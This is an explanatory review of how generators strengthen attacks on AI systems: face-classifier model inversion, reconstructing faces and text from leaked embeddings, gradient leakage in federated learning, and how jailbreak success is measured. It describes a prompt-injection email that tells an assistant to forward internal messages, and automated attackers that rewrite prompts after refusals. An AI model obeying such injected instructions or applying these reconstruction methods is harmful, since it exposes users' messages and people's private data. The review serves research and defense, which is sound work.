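# How Better Generative Models Strengthen Attacks on Other AI Systems

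## Generative models and the attacks they are used in

A generative model, or generator, is a machine-learning model that produces new images, audio, video or text resembling the data it learned from. Chatbots and image generators are familiar examples. Attackers, and researchers trying to anticipate them, also use generators against other AI systems, called targets. A generator can help reconstruct the private photographs used to train a face classifier, make pictures that an image classifier misclassifies, write messages that bypass a chatbot's safety training, or produce fake video that detection software labels as genuine. These attacks belong to the wider field of adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the field published between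 2021 and July 2024.

Generators have improved very quickly, but it is hard to tell whether the attacks that use them have improved too. This is partly because "improved" can mean several different things, and partly because published comparisons often change much else along with the generator.

### Three kinds of generator

Developers build a generative adversarial network, or GAN, by training two neural networks against each other. The first turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The second learns to distinguish those images from real ones, while training adjusts the first to make its images harder to distinguish. ("Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to an attack.) Developers then usually discard the second network and keep the first, which turns short lists of numbers into realistic images, with similar lists giving similar images. An attacker can search the space of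 all such lists, which is called the latent space.

Diffusion models make images by removing noise. During training, developers add noise to real images in small steps until no picture is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it a little at a time, often guided by a text description. *On quantifying and improving realism of images generated with diffusion* (2023) attributes the displacement of GANs to diffusion models' steadier training and higher quality. Diffusion models are slower at generating images because they typically need many passes through the network, while a GAN needs only one.

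A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it, and writes by repeating that prediction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly during post-training.

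### How a model becomes a target

A model becomes a target once an outsider can access it and stands to gain from its failure. NIST sorts attackers' goals into integrity violations (the model gives the wrong output), privacy compromises (it leaks information about its training data or itself) and availability breakdowns (it stops serving its users). A classifier that reads road signs or recognizes faces is vulnerable to all three.

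Generative models are also targets of attack. Attackers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to provide help its developers trained it to refuse. An assistant that can read and send email is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every assistant that summarizes it.

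Attacks also differ in how much of the target the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target's internals. NIST's strict definition assumes full knowledge, including of the training data, but for most purposes the model's parameters are enough, because they let the attacker calculate how a small change to each pixel or word would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the target or has no access at all. NIST uses "gray-box" for the many cases in between. Queries also vary in how much they reveal. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, distinguish between targets that return a full set of confidence scores, targets that return a single label, and targets that expose an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an input.

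Attackers can have white-box access outside the laboratory when the target is an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. An attacker who cannot see inside the target can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and hope that it transfers to the target.

### Four jobs for a generator

The oldest of the four uses is narrowing a search. Suppose an attacker wants to know what the person labeled "Alice" in a face classifier looks like. The direct method is to adjust the pixels of an image until the classifier labels it "Alice" with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues explain that on deep networks this tends to produce meaningless images, because many patterns that are not faces also score highly. If the attacker instead searches the latent space of a GAN trained on faces, nearly every candidate is a face. The search is also much smaller, because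 a color picture 64 pixels square has 12,288 values to set, while an early GAN of that size might take a hundred numbers as input. Researchers call what the generator has learned about realistic data a generative prior, and they call this kind of reconstruction model inversion. The prior helps only to the extent that the GAN's training data resemble the classifier's private training data.

Generators can also produce natural-looking adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong but a person would still judge correctly, such as a stop sign that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit sign. The classic method adds a calculated pattern of faint noise to a photograph. With a diffusion model, the attacker can instead re-render the scene with different lighting, worn paint or another background, and keep a version that the classifier gets wrong. That version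 looks like an ordinary photograph and has no noise pattern that would reveal the attack.

The third job is writing and revising attacks in language. One model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the first model tries again with that feedback. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the institute AI4I attacked two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play framings worked at most 0.2% of the time over roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a language model rewrote its prompt after a refusal, and one or two rewrites were usually enough.

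Finally, a generator can imitate real media to fool a detector. In the simplest version, the attacker uses the generator's output as it is, without any search or queries. For example, a five-second clip of an invented official at a podium succeeds if the detector scores it as real footage. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of this kind to test detectors.

### Counting successes

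For jailbreaks and prompt injections, researchers usually report an attack success rate. The name is slightly misleading because the figure is the share of goals an attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). If an attacker may try each of 100 forbidden requests 25 times, a request that gets through once counts the same as one that gets through every time.

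The number of tries therefore matters enormously. If each independent try at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 5%, one try gives 5% and 25 tries give 72%, although the attack has not improved in the slightest. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how far this can go. They put 160 requests, unaltered, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random, and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. In an earlier study the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge. (Some of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using dating apps, were hardly harmful to begin with, which flatters both figures.)

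An average single-try success rate also can't be converted into a many-try rate by putting it into the formula, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. If the average is 20% and every goal has that same chance, 25 tries will achieve about 99.6% of the goals. If the attack always works on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, 25 tries will achieve only 20%. Real targets lie between these extremes. In one test that Anthropic reports, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1 with no dedicated filter in place. It succeeded on 9.26% of its attempts, and at least once in 31 of the scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40. The per-attempt and per-scenario results are both accurate, but they give very different impressions of the model.

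A person or a model also has to decide what counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two targets both truly fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Comparisons between attacks can be distorted in the same way. An attack that provokes rambling, made-up answers may be credited with successes that a careful reader would reject.

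Detectors need another measure. A detector gives each item a suspicion score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which an item counts as fake. Raising the threshold misses more fakes but causes fewer false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots this tradeoff, doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. Some detectors score below 50%, which means they tend to rate fakes as less suspicious than real items.

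AUROC does not account for how common fakes are. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real videos would have an excellent AUROC. On a platform where one video in a hundred is fake, it would raise eleven false alarms for every fake it caught.

### What "better" means

People may call one generator more capable than another in any of four senses. The first is realism to people, or how often viewers take its output for real. The second is closeness to the true data distribution, meaning that its outputs taken together show the same variety, in the same proportions, as real data. For images, the usual measure of this is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID means a closer match. The third sense is benchmark performance, such as a language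 model's score on an exam-style test. The fourth is how often attacks made with the generator succeed.

A generator can produce realistic images and still be worthless as a model of human faces. For example, one that returned the same flawless photograph of one man every time would fool any viewer who saw a single picture, but an attacker searching its outputs for Alice's face would find only that man's.

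Real generators show milder versions of the same split. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) collected 207,000 judgments on 41 image generators from more than 1,000 paid participants. The participants found images from diffusion models the most realistic, yet GANs often had the better FID. Which generator is better depends on the task. The realism judgments matter to someone who wants to deceive a person, while someone reconstructing faces needs a generator that covers the right faces, which neither the judgments nor FID measures directly.

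Shykula and colleagues found that clips viewers could hardly tell from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify as fake. A language model may also do very well on an exam but be useless to an attacker because it refuses the work. For this reason, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, trained the refusals out of their attacker models before comparing them.

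### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To show that a better generator strengthens an attack, a study must vary the generator while holding the attack method, query budget, compute and target fixed. The literature contains fewer of these controlled experiments than one might hope.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison that gave two jailbreak methods unequal query budgets. An earlier paper had reported 89% success for its own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established rival. However, the new method drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the rival got only one. The new method may have been better, but this comparison can't establish that.

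Comparisons between attacks can credit a generator with gains that came from other changes. Suppose a recent attack built on a diffusion model recovers more faces than an older attack built on a GAN. The recent attack probably has a better search procedure too, and may run for longer. To isolate the diffusion model's contribution, researchers have to put it into the old attack or put the GAN into the new one. They also have to choose whether to give both generators the same number of candidate images or the same number of network passes. If the diffusion model needs fifty passes per image and the GAN needs one, equal numbers of candidates give the diffusion model about fifty times as many passes, while equal numbers of passes give it about a fiftieth as many candidates. Either choice is defensible, but they can favor different generators, so a study has to state which one it made.

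Replacing only the generator in an attack does not isolate the effect of its quality, since two generators also differ in size, training data and much else. A mediocre GAN trained on celebrity portraits may well outperform a superb one trained on landscapes when the target is a celebrity classifier, but that would not show that quality is irrelevant. Better evidence comes from running the same attack with many generators, ranked on a stated measure, and checking whether success follows the ranking. A study that fails this test can still show that an attack works and how well, but not that the generator is responsible for its success.

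### Frozen and updated targets

Keeping a target's parameters and safeguards fixed makes an experiment fair, but it also limits what the results can show about products. An open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded stays fixed permanently, because the developer cannot update that copy. Old attacks keep working against a fixed target, and new generators can only add to the attacker's options, so the success rate of the best known attack cannot fall.

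No such rule holds for a model that its developer hosts. Bengio and colleagues describe monitoring and updating after release as a regular stage of development. An update may fix the weakness that a better generator found, but it may also achieve little. In Anthropic's coding test, the testers took an attacker trained against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on newer ones. It succeeded on 9.70% of attempts against Fable 5 and 9.26% against its successor, Fable 5.1, and breached 31 of 40 scenarios both times. Switching on a separate check, which inspects incoming material before the model acts on it, cut the figures for Fable 5.1 to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Because the check is outside the model, a developer can add it without retraining anything.

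## Reconstructing training faces from a classifier

An attacker who has copied a face classifier can attack it again with each new generator. If better generators recover more information from the same parameters, a classifier that reveals little about the people in its training photographs today could reveal more in a few years.

In the usual experiment, the target model identifies the person in a photograph from a list of 530 or 1,000 people. The attacker has the model's parameters and its list of labels, but no pictures of those people. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a face-unlock model stolen from a phone by someone who has no information about the owner. The attacker expects to recover a face with enough of the owner's features to identify them, but not an actual training photograph.

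### From pixels to latent codes

Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart introduced pixel search against face classifiers in 2015. As *SoK* (2025) explains in its survey of reconstruction attacks, their method reverses ordinary training by holding the model's parameters fixed and adjusting the image. It repeatedly shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the classifier's confidence.

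Against shallow networks, this attack produced blurry faces that could be identified at better than chance. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) ran it on three deep face classifiers and got only meaningless patterns. The classifiers gave these patterns the intended labels, but a separate face classifier matched none of them to the right person.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, generative model inversion (GMI), searches a generator's latent codes instead of pixels. Later attacks mostly keep its form. The attacker looks for the code

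w* = arg min over w of [ −log P_T(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w) ]

G(w) is the image the generator makes from the code w, and P_T(y | G(w)) is the target's confidence that this image shows person y. "Arg min" means the w that makes the bracketed expression smallest. The log term is about 4.6 when the target's confidence is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so shrinking it means raising the confidence. L_prior is a penalty for unrealistic images, and λ sets how much it counts. Zhang and colleagues computed the penalty with the GAN's second network, which developers usually throw away after training.

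In each round, the attacker generates an image from the current code, feeds it to the target, and works backward through both networks to find how each number in the code affected the result. The attacker then corrects the code slightly and starts another round. GMI ran 1,500 rounds from each of five random starting codes and kept the result with the smallest log term. *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) still presents this as the framework that modern attacks follow.

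A latent search has far fewer numbers to set than a pixel search, and it also has a geometric advantage. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) describes this advantage, drawing on earlier work. A latent search can change the image only in ways that some change to the latent code would produce. Suppose a faint speckle and a broader nose would both raise the target's confidence in "Alice". A pixel search adds both. A generator trained on faces has no code that produces the speckle, so a latent search mostly leaves it out while still broadening the nose.

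Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical account of what an attack can recover at best. For an attacker who starts without any picture of the person, it reduces to

P(x | y) ∝ P_T(y | x) · P(x)

The left side is the probability that person y looks like face x. P(x) is how common such a face is in general, and the attacker estimates it with the generator. P_T(y | x) comes from the target and contains everything specific to Alice. A better generator improves only the estimate of P(x).

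A classifier needs to learn only the features that separate one person from the rest, as Struppek and colleagues point out. Suppose it learned to tell Alice from the other people by her eyes and jaw, and ignores ears. The reconstruction will still have ears, but the generator will supply ones that its training data make likely for such a face. A better generator will make those ears more realistic but no more like Alice's. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes attacks on a finished model as limited by the information in it, and as often missing fine detail.

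### From small GANs to StyleGAN2 and diffusion

Zhang and colleagues trained a small GAN to produce faces 64 pixels square, using photographs of people who were not in the target's training data. GMI's attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second classifier assigned to the intended person, was 28%, 44% and 46% against the three target classifiers. As a control, they also generated realistic faces without using the target. These scored 0%, so GMI's successes depended on information in the target.

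Struppek and colleagues replaced the small GAN with StyleGAN2, a much larger generator already trained to make photorealistic 1,024-by-1,024-pixel faces. The attacker can download it and use it unchanged against any face classifier. The Plug and Play attack starts with one pool of random codes, usually 2,000. For each person, it picks the 200 codes whose images the target classifier scores highest for that person's label, and improves those. It then randomly crops each finished image 100 times and keeps the 50 images whose scores stay highest across the crops. Attack accuracy here is the share of those 50 images that pass, rather than a share of people.

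They also replaced the log term, whose influence on the image weakens as the target's confidence rises. At 99% confidence, it has only a hundredth of its full strength. A search that reaches high confidence early therefore stalls, leaving a face much like the random one it began with. Their replacement, based on distances in a curved space, continues to influence the image at high confidence.

*A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang et al., 2024) keeps the pretrained StyleGAN2 but changes how the attack searches it. The generator builds an image in stages. The paper's method, IF-GMI, first adjusts the input code and then the intermediate results between stages, limiting how far each may move. This lets the attacker generate faces that no single code would produce.

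Diffusion models were harder to fit into these attacks. Many of them predict the noise in a picture rather than the clean picture, so an attacker who wants to include the target's output in the training objective has no finished face to give the target. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) describes this problem and gets around it with a second network that predicts the clean image. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) avoids it with a method that needs only the target's labels. The attacker runs public photographs through the target, records the label for each, trains a diffusion model to produce faces for a given label, and then generates faces for the label "Alice".

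Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, had full access to the target classifier. For each private label, they selected the few public faces that the target scored highest. They trained a diffusion model on these faces paired with their labels, then adjusted a few of its layers using feedback from the target. To reconstruct a face, they started with noise and altered it until it fit the diffusion model and scored well for the chosen label on the target. The images were closer to real data than those from earlier attacks, with FID 20% lower on average, but they described the attack accuracy only as "competitive".

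The table shows what changed in each published comparison. The targets differ between rows, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. All the percentages come from a second classifier.

| Comparison | Attack accuracy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: pixel search, then GMI | 0% → 46% | A generator and a realism penalty added |
| Struppek and colleagues: GMI, then Plug and Play | 13.11% → 88.46% | Generator and search |
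| Struppek and colleagues: VMI (an earlier attack), then Plug and Play | 61.63% → 88.46% | Search only, on the same StyleGAN2 |
| Struppek and colleagues: Plug and Play with BigGAN, then with StyleGAN2 | 57.66% → 93.95% | Generator only |
| Qiu and colleagues: Plug and Play, then IF-GMI, with a generator trained on photographs | 96.2% → 97.9% | Search only |
| Qiu and colleagues: the same, with a generator trained on paintings | 62.8% → 94.9% | Search only |
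| Li and colleagues: GAN attacks, then diffusion | "Competitive" | Generator, its training, loss and search |
| Smith and colleagues: Plug and Play, then an adjusted version | 82.3% → 96.9% | Search only (loss and step size) |

The most impressive jump, from 13% to 88%, is one of the least informative about the generator's effect, because Struppek and colleagues changed nearly everything at once. Their BigGAN test is the only row where they changed only the generator. They trained BigGAN, another GAN design, on the same collection of faces at 256 by 256 pixels. The attack did worse with BigGAN, and they suspect this is because its pictures were visibly worse.

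That is evidence that quality matters, but it isn't very strong. They spent little time tuning BigGAN. StyleGAN2 is also easier to search regardless of how good its pictures look, because its internal code keeps features such as hair and face shape more separate. In another test they added a realism penalty like GMI's to their attack. The images came slightly closer to real data, with FID falling from 46.30 to 45.64, but accuracy fell from 93.95% to 79.43%.

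Changing only the search can produce gains of similar size. When Struppek and colleagues kept StyleGAN2 but returned to the log term, accuracy dropped to 76.02%. Smith and colleagues attacked a classifier whose developers had deliberately trained it to be overconfident, a defense that disrupts the signal the search follows. Plug and Play scored 10.5% against it. With the same generator but a different loss and a step size ten times larger, the attack scored 69.2%.

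### Faces that only a classifier recognizes

Zhang and colleagues scored the reconstructions with a second classifier, a different network trained to recognize the same people, because a reconstruction might exploit some quirk of the target without looking like anyone. This safeguard works only if the two networks have different quirks.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that they often share them. Their argument starts with a distinction between two types of adversarial example. In the familiar Type II, the image looks the same to a person but the model's answer changes. In Type I, the image changes so much that a person sees something else, and the model's answer stays the same. If f is the model and h is an ideal judge, a Type I example x′ made from an image x satisfies

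f(x′) = f(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Let x be a photograph of Alice and x′ a reconstruction that the target labels "Alice" although it looks like someone else. A failed reconstruction of this kind meets both conditions for a Type I adversarial example.

The equivalence proves little by itself, because any photograph of a stranger that the classifier wrongly labeled as Alice would satisfy the same two conditions. The substantive claim is that the evaluator misclassifies failed reconstructions in the same way as the target. Adversarial examples often transfer like this between models trained on similar data for the same task, and the evaluator in these studies is trained for the same task on the same private photographs as the target.

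To test this, Ho and colleagues ran Plug and Play against a classifier trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities. They collected the reconstructions that did not depict the intended person and gave them to the usual evaluator, which labeled 89.04% of them as the intended person. For comparison, they assigned a random celebrity's name to each of an equal number of ordinary photographs of strangers. The evaluator's label matched the assigned name for 0.94% of these. With an evaluator of a different design, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%.

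The gap is very large, but random strangers are a weak control because they seldom look much like the target. A reconstruction can have Alice's hair, age and jaw and still not be Alice, and a classifier that must choose one of 530 names might reasonably choose hers. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect partial likeness rather than features that are meaningless to people. Photographs of look-alikes would have been a better control.

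Ho and colleagues also proposed replacing the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target person and asked whether they showed the same individual. Because Gemini was not trained to tell those particular people apart, it is less likely to share the attacked classifier's quirks. On pairs of real photographs, it answered yes for 93.84% of pairs showing the same person and 4.41% of pairs showing different people.

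They then rescored 27 published combinations of attack, target and training data. For Plug and Play against one FaceScrub classifier, accuracy fell from 91.39% by the usual measure to 28.37%. The highest rescored accuracy among the 27 was just under 80%, although several of the attacks had scored above 90% by the usual measure. In the Plug and Play case, the usual evaluator could barely distinguish good reconstructions from bad ones, passing 94.58% of the faces that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those that Gemini rejected.

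Gemini can be wrong about whether two faces match, so Ho and colleagues checked it against people. Four participants judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the faces that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those they rejected, so it errs toward leniency. In another comparison with human judgments, the false-positive rate was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the usual evaluator. The usual evaluator's rate is high, but only about half the 90% found for Plug and Play when Gemini's judgments were treated as correct. The samples differ, and the evidence that the usual evaluator overstates the attacks' success is stronger than the evidence for how much.

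Smith and colleagues found that the usual evaluator can also score reconstructions too low. They scored the same saved images with the standard evaluator and with a version hardened by adversarial training, which makes a network rely more on features that people can see. Switching to the hardened evaluator lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 46.3% for an ordinary target, but raised it from 43.0% to 90.1% for a target that had itself undergone strong adversarial training. The standard evaluator had apparently missed real facial structure in the images from the second target. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth and did not have people judge the faces. Their new attack's 96.9% score comes from a standard evaluator.

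### Realistic faces and correct faces

The rescored results still show leakage. Even 28% is far higher than strangers' faces would score, and several attacks on classifiers trained on CelebA, another celebrity collection, still scored between 65% and 80%. In eight pairs of results, Ho and colleagues kept the attack and target the same and changed only the faces used to train the generator. Gemini's acceptance rate was about 25 to 35 percentage points lower in every pair when those faces were less like the target's.

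Qiu and colleagues' most striking result was the rise to 94.9% with a generator trained on paintings. When Ho and colleagues ran IF-GMI with such a generator, the usual evaluator accepted 72.50% of the faces, but Gemini accepted 1.56%. With a generator trained on photographs, Gemini accepted 34.46%. The improved search had probably become better at producing faces that classifiers accept, without making them look much more like the real people.

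The other seven pairs are more surprising, because the generators trained on 30,000 CelebA images did better than those trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality photographs. The targets had also been trained on CelebA, though on different people, so the smaller collection was the better match. Against one target, the success rate of an attack called PLGMI fell from 73.73% to 48.47% when its generator was trained on FFHQ instead of CelebA.

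Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019, using a second classifier as judge. When they trained their GAN on a different set of celebrities, with more sunglasses, accuracy against one target fell from 78% to 48%. Rotating and cropping the new faces to match the target's data brought it back to 67%. Cutting the number of people in the original training set from 1,000 to 100 cost only six points. (Accuracy is higher here than in their main test, apparently because the attacker also had a photograph with the middle of the face masked.)

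These experiments show that a generator helps more when its faces resemble the target's training data, but not that a more realistic generator helps more. The comparison that comes closest to testing the effect of realism is BigGAN against StyleGAN2, which Ho and colleagues did not rescore.

Their results allow a rough comparison of attacks. Gemini accepted 36% to 38% of the faces from KEDMI, an older attack designed around a 64-pixel GAN, when its generator had trained on FFHQ. It accepted 27% to 47% of those from Plug and Play, which used StyleGAN2 trained on the same collection. The people, targets and searches differ, and small pictures may be easier to accept because they show fewer details that could be wrong. Still, in Struppek and colleagues' comparison by the usual measure, the same two attacks had scored 5.72% and 88.46% respectively. Much of the apparent improvement from small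 GANs to StyleGAN2 may have been only in scoring well on that measure.

Li and colleagues' diffusion results fit this reading, since their images became more realistic without a clear gain in accuracy. The statistical account also fits, because in it the target contributes the same amount whatever the generator. On present evidence, a more realistic generator produces more convincing faces, but no one has shown that more of those faces show the right person. A direct test would be to train several generators of different quality on the same photographs, use them in one attack with the same search budget, and ask people to judge the results.

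The attacker has no such judges. Struppek and colleagues show three different faces that a classifier scored at nearly 100% for the same name, though none resembles the target person. They note that an attacker may spot an unrealistic picture but can hardly tell a realistic wrong face from a right one. Their random-crop test removes some of the failures, but Gemini still rejected most of the faces from their attack for five of the six face classifiers tested without defenses, and just over half for the sixth. Someone using the attack to learn whose faces were used to train a stolen classifier would therefore often get a photorealistic picture of a stranger, with no warning that it was wrong.

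## Recovering private inputs from embeddings and gradients

Attackers can sometimes get an embedding or gradient that a system computed from one particular record, and try to reconstruct the record from it. Either is more specific than a finished classifier, which keeps only what it needed to learn about the people in its training data. A face-unlock system stores an embedding of its owner's face, and a document search tool stores an embedding of every passage. A phone that helps to train a shared model sends out a gradient, a list of how each of the model's parameters should change to fit the phone's data better. Companies often treat embeddings and gradients as safer to store or send than the original photograph or text.

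### Faces from leaked embeddings

Face recognizers compare two faces by comparing their embeddings. Two recognizers give the same photograph quite different embeddings, because each network arranges the numbers in its embeddings differently.

Some diffusion models generate new pictures of a person from a face embedding, but each works with only one recognizer's embeddings. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) overcomes this limit with an adapter, a small network that translates one recognizer's embeddings into another's. To train it, the attacker runs public photographs through both recognizers and adjusts the adapter until its translations match the second recognizer's embeddings. The attacker needs only black-box access to the recognizer that produced the leaked embedding. The attacker then passes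 that embedding through the adapter and into the diffusion model, which in the paper was trained on 42 million face images.

In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) used a different pretrained diffusion model and a three-layer adapter. They generated five images from each embedding and tested them on four other recognizers, each set to accept about 1% of strangers. Their success rate is the share of generated images accepted, averaged over the four recognizers.

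They compared their attack with two that use GANs. FaceTI trains a network to turn embeddings into latent codes for StyleGAN3. MAP2V needs no training and searches a StyleGAN's latent space separately for each face. The column headings below give the recognizer that produced the leaked embeddings (IRSE50 or IR152) and the dataset the photographs came from. CelebA-HQ contains sharp celebrity portraits, while the LFW pictures were only 112 pixels square.

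| Attack | Generator | IRSE50, CelebA-HQ | IR152, CelebA-HQ | IRSE50, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTI | GAN | 72.7% | 66.0% | 58.6% |
| MAP2V | GAN | 77.9% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| Han and colleagues, conventional adapter | Diffusion | 81.5% | 71.4% | 60.3% |
| Han and colleagues, preferred adapter | Diffusion | 83.7% | 77.2% | 63.3% |

The preferred adapter also learns the shape of the curves it applies to its inputs, which a conventional network leaves fixed. The diffusion attack with that adapter beat both GAN attacks on the celebrity portraits, but it differed from them in method as well as in generator. The last two rows use the same diffusion model, and changing only the adapter moved the result by 2.2 to 5.8 points, about as much as the diffusion attack's lead over MAP2V. The diffusion attack lost to MAP2V on IR152 when it used the conventional adapter, and it lost on the LFW pictures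 with either adapter. Its gain in speed is much clearer, at 2.6 seconds per image against 111 for MAP2V.

*CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) kept StyleGAN3, a GAN, as the generator and improved on earlier attacks by adding a network that predicts the shape of the eyes, nose and mouth from the leaked embedding. The resulting faces had sharper features, and recognizers identified them more accurately. Because the predictions come from the embedding, they can't add new information about the person, but they probably help the generator make better use of the information the embedding already holds.

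The embedding itself matters. When Han and colleagues gave the diffusion model untranslated IRSE50 embeddings, the four recognizers accepted only 7.5% of the faces. (As in classifier inversion, recognizers can share false positives, so the 83.7% figure may overstate how often a person would see the likeness.) Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also found that more accurate recognizers were more vulnerable. This makes sense because a recognizer can tell people apart only if its embeddings record what distinguishes them.

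### Text by guessing and correcting

Software that lets a chatbot search a company's documents usually stores an embedding of each passage. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could often turn such embeddings back into text with a method called vec2text. Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026).

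The attack uses two language models. The first, trained on millions of passages paired with their embeddings, turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker then embeds that guess through the provider's ordinary interface. The second model, called the corrector, receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a new guess. If the hidden text is a question about early symptoms of kidney disease and the first guess is about signs of liver disease, the difference between the embeddings may be enough for the corrector to replace "liver" with "kidney". In Elaasar and Lopes' tests, the attack made up to five corrections and stopped early if the guesses were no longer getting closer.

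The test used 800 texts of each type, all between 60 and 80 characters long. Ignoring capitalization, the attack exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It recovered less from Mistral's model, with 31.6% of the health-related instructions and 18.5% of the general ones.

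The exact matches are good evidence of a leak, because an attacker could rarely guess a 70-character sentence word for word without some information about it. It is harder to tell how much of each sentence came from the embedding, since many health questions start with the same few phrases, which a language model can supply once it knows the topic. Elaasar and Lopes suggest this as a possible reason for the high score, but they did not test the attack without the embedding. They also didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which may matter more to a victim than the wording.

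Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, did run such a baseline. Their attack needs far fewer leaked examples because it separates learning to write from learning to read the target's embeddings. The attacker first trains a text generator on public sentences and the embeddings of a surrogate model. A table of numbers, W, then translates the target's embeddings into the surrogate's. The attacker chooses W to minimize

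Σ ‖e_A − e_V W‖²

where e_V and e_A are the target's and the surrogate's embeddings of the same leaked sentence, and the sum runs over all the leaked sentences. This is ordinary least squares, which a computer solves in one step.

With 1,000 leaked pairs of text and embedding, the attack scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L, a 0-to-100 measure of how much of the original wording reappears in the same order. Random embeddings scored 7, roughly what the generator achieves just by writing plausible sentences. Vec2text, trained on the same 1,000 pairs, stayed below 18. With a single leaked pair, the attack scored about 10, not much better than random, though Chen and colleagues describe it as partially successful.

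### Images from shared gradients

In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update from its own records, and the server combines the updates. A server that follows the rules can still study each update, unless the participants use encryption to hide the individual ones.

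To recover an image, the server proposes one, computes the gradient that this image would have produced, and adjusts the image to bring that gradient closer to the one it received. With a generator, it runs the same latent search that attackers use against a face classifier, but tries to match a gradient instead of raising the classifier's confidence:

z* = arg min over z of [ D(∇L(G(z)), g) + R(z) ]

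Here g is the gradient received and ∇L(G(z)) is the gradient that the generated image would produce. D measures how far apart the two are, and R penalizes unlikely codes.

Different images can produce nearly the same gradient. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters and so gives the server less information. The search often returned pictures with their patches in the wrong places. Having a generator barely helped. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, the GAN-based attack scored 15.77 decibels on PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy on which higher is better, while GradViT, an attack without a generator, scored 15.03.

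They then had the server specify a slightly different model, with trainable position parameters in every layer. The gradients of these parameters reveal where each patch belongs. With the same generator, PSNR rose to 25.91 dB. A gain of ten decibels means the squared pixel error falls to about a tenth. GradViT received the same extra information and reached only 16.62 dB, so the generator was very useful once it had enough information. These results are for updates computed from a single image. The gain was still large with four images per update but small with 16 or 32.

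*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to repair the output of existing gradient attacks. The attacker runs one of these attacks on public images and pairs each flawed reconstruction with its original. The diffusion model learns from these pairs to correct that attack's typical errors, and then cleans up reconstructions of private images.

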